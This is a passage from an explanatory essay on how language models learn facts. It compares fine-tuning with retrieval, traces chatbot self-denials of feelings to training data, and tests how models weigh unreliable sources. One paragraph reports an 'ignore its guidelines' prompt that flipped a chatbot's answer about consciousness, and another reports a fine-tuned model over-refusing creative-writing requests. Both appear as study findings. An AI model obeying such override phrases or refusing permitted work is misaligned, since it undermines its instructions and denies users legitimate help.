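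When the researchers asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on the original answers refused 4 times, and 36.0% of its claims were correct. The model trained on the rewritten answers refused 252 times, and 56.2% of its claims were correct, but it made only about half as many correct claims in total (2,561 compared with 5,061). On a broader set of 500 subjects, the share of correct claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, with far fewer refusals. General abilities such as coding and mathematics hardly changed.

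Almost all of the new model's refusals concerned people about whom the other model had made things up. But it was sometimes too cautious, turning down some requests for creative writing. FLAME, an earlier method that trains the model on its own answers without checking them, didn't help.

Another experiment comes closest to testing Schulman's argument directly. Becker and colleagues made three versions of the training set with the same questions and the same 302 refusals, but different proportions of known and unknown claims in the answers.

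| Known claims among the factual ones | Refusals out of 500 | Correct claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on refusals equally often, but only one regularly refused questions about obscure people. The answers in its training set were mostly ones it already knew, so it could learn to answer when it knew something and refuse when it didn't. In the other two sets, many of the answers contained facts the model didn't know. Forgetting can't easily explain this difference, because a model that had only lost facts would have more reason to refuse. Models do seem to learn the general lesson that Schulman feared.

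The researchers ran this comparison with only one model, and the answers in the last version also contained fewer claims. The damage also didn't rise steadily with the share of unknown claims, since having half the claims unknown did as much harm as having all of them unknown.

A model can still learn facts from sample answers. Kaplan and colleagues' models learned more than 90% of the facts in theirs, but the models were trained on those facts many times. A typical collection of sample answers mentions a fact once, which may teach a model to sound as if it knows the fact without teaching it the fact. Becker and colleagues recommend supplying new facts through further training on documents or by looking them up, and using sample answers only to teach a model how to express what it already knows.

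### Where a chatbot's statements about itself come from

Sometimes even the writer of a sample answer doesn't know whether it is true. When a user asks a chatbot whether it has feelings, the usual reply begins "As an AI language model, I don't have". *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced this wording to the training text.

She used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, because their developers have published copies saved at many points in training. She put a fixed set of 40 items to these copies, 66 from pretraining and three from the later stages of OLMo 2. She also counted phrases in two bodies of pretraining text, the Pile and Dolma, and in two much smaller collections that OLMo's developers used afterwards. One consists of sample dialogues. The other consists of pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and serves for preference optimization, which trains a model to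 favor the better one. These are the occurrences per billion tokens:

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Sample dialogues | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The OLMo model did not pick up the formula from the web, though Šekrst had expected it to because Dolma contains chatbot transcripts. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the model continued the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "access" 96% of the time and with "feelings" 0.1% of the time. Training on the sample dialogues, about 0.65 billion tokens, raised the figure for "feelings" to 25%. The pretrained model could already write about a chatbot that denies being conscious, but mostly when prompted to continue a story. After training on the dialogues, it answered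 as this character by default.

This is an unusually well-documented case of a model learning to assert something because someone wrote it into the training text. Neither the people who wrote the dialogues nor those who ranked the answers had access to the model's internal states, so the same training would have taught the model to deny having feelings even if it had them.

Šekrst then proposes two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence that the statement is true. The reference condition requires that "I" refer to the system that produces the sentence. Pretrained models fail it because their "I" refers to whatever character the text supplies, such as a person in an interview. She doesn't claim that finished chatbots fail it, but their statements about themselves change with the wording of the prompt. When asked plainly whether it was conscious, the finished OLMo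 chatbot answered no in 23 of 25 tries. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25. When she removed the invisible markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the share of replies in which it referred to itself as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%.

The causation condition requires that the state a speaker reports help produce the report. If a friend tells you it is raining, you learn about the weather because the rain is part of the reason she spoke. You can't learn today's weather from a tape of her saying the same words last year. Šekrst found that the training text accounts for the form of the denials without reference to any internal state. Because people also learn from others how to talk about feelings, she concludes only that the condition is "not met", not that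 no state contributes. For people, there is separate evidence that the reports depend on the feelings. To get such evidence for a model, researchers would have to identify a state without relying on what the model says, change it while keeping the prompt the same, and see whether the report changes. She cites an experiment by Jack Lindsey in which Anthropic's most capable models detected, about 20% of the time, a concept he had inserted into their activations.

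These conditions concern the model as a witness, and a model that fails them may still have learned something as a hearer. A woman who states her date of birth doesn't directly meet the causation condition either, because she doesn't remember being born, but she knows the date because her parents told her. Similarly, a model could learn from sample dialogues that it is a language model, which is true and which the writers knew. But it couldn't learn from them that it isn't conscious if nobody who wrote or chose them knew that. The OLMo chatbot also doesn't seem to have a settled belief about whether it is conscious, since an instruction easily reverses its answer.

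The study does not settle whether any model is conscious. A trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained claim to have feelings, so both sides of the question need evidence other than what these chatbots say. Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion weights, and she could not trace the history of the largest commercial models, whose training text is secret. The developers of those commercial models may train them to express uncertainty about consciousness instead of denying it, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its published guidelines. That uncertainty would not be evidence either, unless it depended on something inside the model besides the training that produced the words.

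## Training on a text compared with reading it at the time of answering

A developer who wants a model to answer questions about Ardenia can train it on a gazetteer, or she can leave the weights unchanged and have software add the relevant page to the prompt whenever someone asks. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the second method, retrieval augmentation, as the default for companies whose models must answer questions about private documents.

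### How retrieval works

In the common version that Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, a system for answering questions from a gazetteer would work like this:

1. Split the gazetteer into short passages.
2. Run each passage through an embedding model, a network that gives texts on similar subjects similar vectors. Store the vectors as an index.
3. When a user asks "What is the capital of Ardenia?", turn the question into a vector with the same network.
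4. Multiply the question's vector by each stored vector, number by number, add up the results, and pick the passages with the highest totals.
5. Put those passages in the prompt with the question, and let the model answer.

In an invented example, the question's vector is (1, 0.2). A passage about Ardenian cities with the vector (0.9, 0.3) scores 0.96, one about Ardenian money with (0.4, 0.8) scores 0.56, and one about a Norwegian lake with (−0.2, 0.1) scores −0.18. A system that fetches only the highest-scoring passage gives the model the one about Ardenian cities, which contains the name Velm.

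If the government moves to Dorn, the developer replaces that passage and computes one new vector, and the next user gets the answer "Dorn". A model with "Velm" in its weights needs more training, and even then the old answer may come back. Hou, An and colleagues (2026) built a test for this problem in *From Memorization to Absorption*. They train a model on documents that contradict the answers it already gives, ask each question several times, and count a failure if the old answer appears even once.

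If the developer adds the new passage to the index but forgets to remove the old one, the search may fetch either or both. The search may also fetch the wrong passage, such as one about postage when a user asks where to write to Ardenia's prime minister, and the model will probably repeat what is in it. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in some newer systems the model decides when to search. Hou and colleagues point out that a model with partial knowledge of a subject may then give a confident wrong answer without searching.

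### Accuracy and cost

Ovadia and colleagues compare the two methods to two students taking an exam, one who has the textbook only during the exam and one who studied it beforehand but can't bring it. To see which method works better, they had GPT-4 write 910 four-choice questions from Wikipedia text about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. They trained some models on the text alone and others on the text with ten paraphrases of each passage.

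| Model | No help | Retrieval | Trained on text | Trained with paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval worked much better than training, and it worked slightly less well when the model was trained first. But ten paraphrases are few compared with the amount of rewriting that later researchers used.

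In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 117 news articles and up to 40 reworded versions of each. With enough versions in several styles, including questions and answers, the model did about as well as one that retrieved the single best-matching article. Without the question-and-answer versions, it did about as well as one that retrieved five short passages. Retrieving passages worked noticeably worse than retrieving a whole article, perhaps because splitting an article can separate a statement such as "the city became the capital in 1921" from the city's name.

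The same researchers found that putting retrieved news in front of unrelated questions, such as ones about school science, lowered accuracy more than almost any of their training methods did. This is a good reason not to search for every question, but a weak objection to systems that search only when necessary.

Training might have an advantage on questions that combine several facts, since a search can miss one of them. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three models of about 7 billion weights on such questions about events of 2024, with four choices each. The models scored 28% to 33% without further training or retrieval, 32% to 39% after training on articles, 65% to 75% with retrieval, and 81% to 88% after training on questions and answers.

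The fine-tuned models in the last result may have done better without learning many facts. The researchers trained only small sets of weights added to the attention layers, and in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, models learned just 1% of new facts when training changed only those layers. The training also rewarded picking the right option from a machine-written list, so the models may have learned what right options tend to look like. Testing them on events missing from their training would help to distinguish this from learning the facts.

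The best evidence that training can match retrieval comes from Han and colleagues, who trained models on a mixture of rewritten documents and explained answers. Their retrieval system was fairly strong. It found the 128 most similar passages, then used a second model to choose the best eight for the prompt.

| Texts | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
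| Stories | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical records | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Medical records | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Financial reports | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Financial reports | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six comparisons, though mostly by small margins. The financial test has only 150 questions, so its gaps are just five and seven questions. The eight retrieved passages may also be too few to answer a question about a whole story. The evidence is clearer that the two methods work well together, since combining them did best every time. This reverses what Ovadia and colleagues found, probably because the training was so much better.

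That training required a great deal of text. From their fitted curves, Han and colleagues estimate that a model with 14 billion weights needs about 102 times as much rewritten text as there was original text to match retrieval, and that a model with 1.7 billion needs 813 times as much. They estimate the computation as

2MD + 6ND

where M is the number of weights in the model that writes the text, N is the number in the model that trains on it, and D is the number of tokens. For their largest run, with 70 billion, 8 billion and 700 million, this comes to 1.3 × 10^20 operations, or 18.5 hours on one H100 chip at its theoretical top speed. Real training runs are slower.

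Retrieval avoids the training run but makes every prompt longer. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) reports an average cost of about $0.0045 with retrieval, compared with $0.118 when the prompt contained much more of the documents. These figures leave out the cost of the search. Whether training or retrieval is cheaper depends on how many questions people ask and how often the documents change. In an invented example where a training run costs $200 and retrieved passages add $0.004 to each question, training would pay for itself after 50,000 questions, provided that the facts in the documents did not change before then.

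### Whether a model judges a source better when it can see it

When a model reads a page from a hoax site, the site's name can be right beside the claim, which should make it easier for the model to be a careful hearer. Slocum and colleagues found that warnings in training documents hardly reduced belief in plausible false claims, but a model might still heed a warning it reads while answering.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested this in *The SMeL Test*. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, each in the style of a particular website and labelled with its address. In one pair, an agency has a budget of $11 billion according to a page labelled as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and $9.5 billion according to a piece of fan fiction. They prompted the models they were testing to disregard untrustworthy sources.

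Models did worst when the only document with an answer was unreliable. They should have replied that they didn't know, but OpenAI's o3 repeated claims from fan fiction, the anonymous forum 4chan and unattributed rants at least 99% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best but still repeated them 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the source.

They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. For most pairs of sources, o3 gave the wrong figure 1% to 8% of the time, compared with 10% to 34% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. But when o3 wrote a summary from two such documents, it included material from the unreliable one 41% to 87% of the time.

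All the models could rank the sources correctly when asked, so ignorance of the sources doesn't explain the errors. In one test, the researchers inserted conflicting claims about the color of Colin Powell's shirt into real news articles. Gemini said that the Reuters article was more trustworthy than the other, but still answered that it didn't know the color.

The test of bad sources on their own is strict because only declining to answer counted as correct. A reply such as "according to a fan-fiction story, $9.5 billion" would presumably have counted as an error, although a careful person might well say that. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study. Even so, a model that can identify a source as bad but repeats its claim as fact has not used that information in its answer.

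A more exact standard comes from Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a degree of confidence. Evidence for a claim should raise one's confidence in it, evidence against it should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it alone. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, put different kinds of evidence in the prompt and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for an answer and a level of confidence. These are GPT-4o's averages on 200 science questions:

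| Evidence in the prompt | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct explanation with some false statements added | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| False statements only | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Explanation of something else | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Right answer reached by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% |

GPT-4o followed the rule for good evidence but lost confidence when it read something irrelevant. The most important result for testimony is that the model often adopted the answer of someone who was only guessing and remained about 90% confident. In another test, models expressed more confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post, but they weren't always more accurate.

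These figures are hard to compare with the Bayesian rules because they measure the model's confidence in whichever answer it gives. If false evidence leads a model to switch from Velm to Dorn, high confidence in Dorn doesn't break the rule that confidence in Velm should fall. A cleaner test measures confidence in the same answer throughout.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* They told models that an adviser was right with a stated probability r, and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options, then told them which option the adviser had picked. Suppose he picks Velm. He would do so with probability r if Velm is correct, and with probability (1 − r)/3 if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on Velm by the first number divided by the second:

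new odds = old odds × 3r / (1 − r)

For an adviser who is right 25% of the time, this factor is 0.75/0.75 = 1, so his advice shouldn't change anyone's mind, because he does no better than someone who picks one of the four options at random. If he is right half the time, the factor is 3, and a hearer who was 40% confident in Velm (odds of 2 to 3) should become 67% confident (odds of 2 to 1). If he is never right and he chooses Velm, the hearer should rule Velm out.

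The researchers tried this on 200 questions for each of two small models that reason before answering. They picked which option to suggest without regard to whether it was correct. The last two columns show how often each model answered with that option.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Effect the advice should have | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 0% | Rule the option out | 79.1% | 73.2% |
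| 25% | None | 84.6% | 71.8% |
| 50% | Triple the odds | 86.6% | 71.9% |
| 100% | Make it certain | 96.0% | 77.7% |

Both models moved sharply toward the answers of an adviser who was supposedly always wrong. They did take some information about the source into account, since they followed a professor more than a dog and moved away from an option when the professor said it was wrong. But some of their reasoning was very odd. For example, Qwen wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition" on one question.

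Guo and colleagues also put the advice inside a mock web page, as a retrieval system would, and sometimes added a warning not to rely on it. A professor's suggestion typically multiplied Qwen's odds on the suggested option by about 39 without the warning and about 5.5 with it. The warning reduced the advice's influence but did not eliminate it, which would have brought the factor down to 1. The researchers had to use very small models because each question took hundreds of runs, and larger models may follow bad advice less.

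Putting a text in the prompt thus gives a model a better chance to judge it than training on it does. Models that reason often do judge the text when two sources disagree, but they are much worse at rejecting a bad source when no better one is available, which is also when people most need to look something up.

### Citing, checking and withdrawing

Suppose the gazetteer's publisher announces that an employee invented the page on Ardenia. A system that uses retrieval can cite the page in its answer, so a reader can open it and compare it with the announcement. The developer can also delete the page, and the system will then stop relying on it.

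Information is harder to remove from a model's weights after fine-tuning than from a text the model reads at the time of answering. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that storing knowledge in weights makes it expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. The model may be unable to identify the source itself, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues probed their models and found no sign that they kept track of which source had supplied a definition.

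A citation doesn't prove that an answer came from the cited page. The model may have already learned "Velm" in training and then found a page with the same answer. A developer can check this by changing "Velm" to "Dorn" on the page and asking again. If the model still answers "Velm" and cites the page, its answer didn't come from the page.

Training can preserve some information about sources. Han and colleagues put the name of the story or company in each training document, because models learned less without it. The name mainly helps the model learn what a fact is about, such as whose profits rose by 3%, rather than whether to trust whoever reported it. Ahdritz and Kleiman think models usually have to infer a document's source from its style, since pretraining text doesn't come with source labels. They suggest labelling training documents with their web addresses, which other researchers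 have tried on a small scale. A model that had learned "according to this gazetteer, the capital is Velm" could at least lower its confidence when it read the publisher's announcement.

### Whether the model, the system or neither knows

Ovadia and colleagues treat retrieval and fine-tuning as two ways of giving a model knowledge. They say a model has some knowledge of a subject if it answers questions about it better than random guessing would, and they include answers the model gives with the help of retrieved documents. Hou and colleagues object that retrieved facts stay outside the model's weights, so the model can't reason with them natively or combine them with what it already knows.

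The objection is right about where the facts are but understates what a model can do with them. Lampinen and colleagues found that models often reason better with a text in the prompt than after training on it. But a model can't use a page that the search didn't fetch. If the search misses the news about Dorn, the model may give bad advice about embassies.

The same question arises for a person who relies on a notebook. A woman with a poor memory might write down everything she needs, carry the notebook everywhere and trust it completely. When someone asks her for the capital of Ardenia, she opens it and answers "Velm". She surely knows the capital once she has read the entry, as any reader would, but it is less clear whether she knew it before she opened the notebook.

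The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that outside resources can be part of a person's cognitive system if they are integrated closely enough. On that view, the woman may have known the capital all along, just as people know their own phone number when they aren't thinking about it. Her case is strong because she wrote the entries herself and once believed each of them.

A model with a document store is a weaker case. It didn't write or approve the documents, and someone could replace them overnight without anything alerting it to the change. It is more like a clerk at an information desk whose colleague hands her a slip with the relevant information each time a visitor asks a question. If she forgets each slip when the visitor leaves, we wouldn't say that she knows the capital that evening, even though the desk as a whole has answered correctly all day.

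Reynolds prefers to assess what he calls the "arrangement", which is a model together with whatever records, tools and reviewers can affect its answer to a particular question. He notes the similarity to Clark and Chalmers but doesn't require an arrangement to think. He excludes anything that can't affect the answer, because otherwise every chatbot would get credit for all of human science. For example, an atlas in the national library isn't part of the arrangement if nothing in it can reach the answer, however good the atlas is.

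This is a good way to predict errors, but it doesn't settle whether the model or the system knows the capital. If models can know anything, the most natural view is that the model knows the capital while the page is in its prompt and it has understood the page, and stops knowing it when the conversation ends. Between conversations, it seems enough to say that the system can find out. Someone who thinks knowledge is the ability to get things right when it matters could say the system knows the capital even then. Someone who thinks models have no beliefs will say that neither the model nor the system knows it, since adding an index of documents doesn't supply any.

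### Forgetting where one learned something

A fine-tuned model is more like an adult who can say that Canberra is the capital of Australia but not where they learned it. We usually count such people as knowing. If knowledge required remembering its source, people would lose most of what they know as they forgot where they learned it, even if they still believed all of it.

A forgotten source is a harder case when the source was bad. Suppose Anna read in a careful gazetteer that Velm is the capital, and Beth read it on a hoax site that happened to be right. Ten years later, both remember only that Velm is the capital, and they are equally sure of it. If knowledge depends on the reasons they can give now, either both know it or neither does. If it depends on how they came to believe it, Anna knows and Beth doesn't.

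The second answer seems better, because forgetting shouldn't improve a belief. Beth had no good reason to believe the hoax site, and she didn't acquire one by forgetting that she had read it. A defender of the first answer could reply that she now has a reason, because most of the capitals she remembers are right. But that is a reason to trust her memory of capitals in general, and her belief about Velm is still true only by luck.

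If this is right, losing the source doesn't by itself prevent a fine-tuned model from knowing the capital, but it doesn't turn a lucky belief into knowledge either. Forgetting the source is still a disadvantage, because neither woman can tell whether news of the hoax affects her own belief. A model's developer, however, can keep a copy of every document used in fine-tuning and search the copies for "Velm". If the only match is the hoax site, she can retrain the model or put a correction in its prompt.
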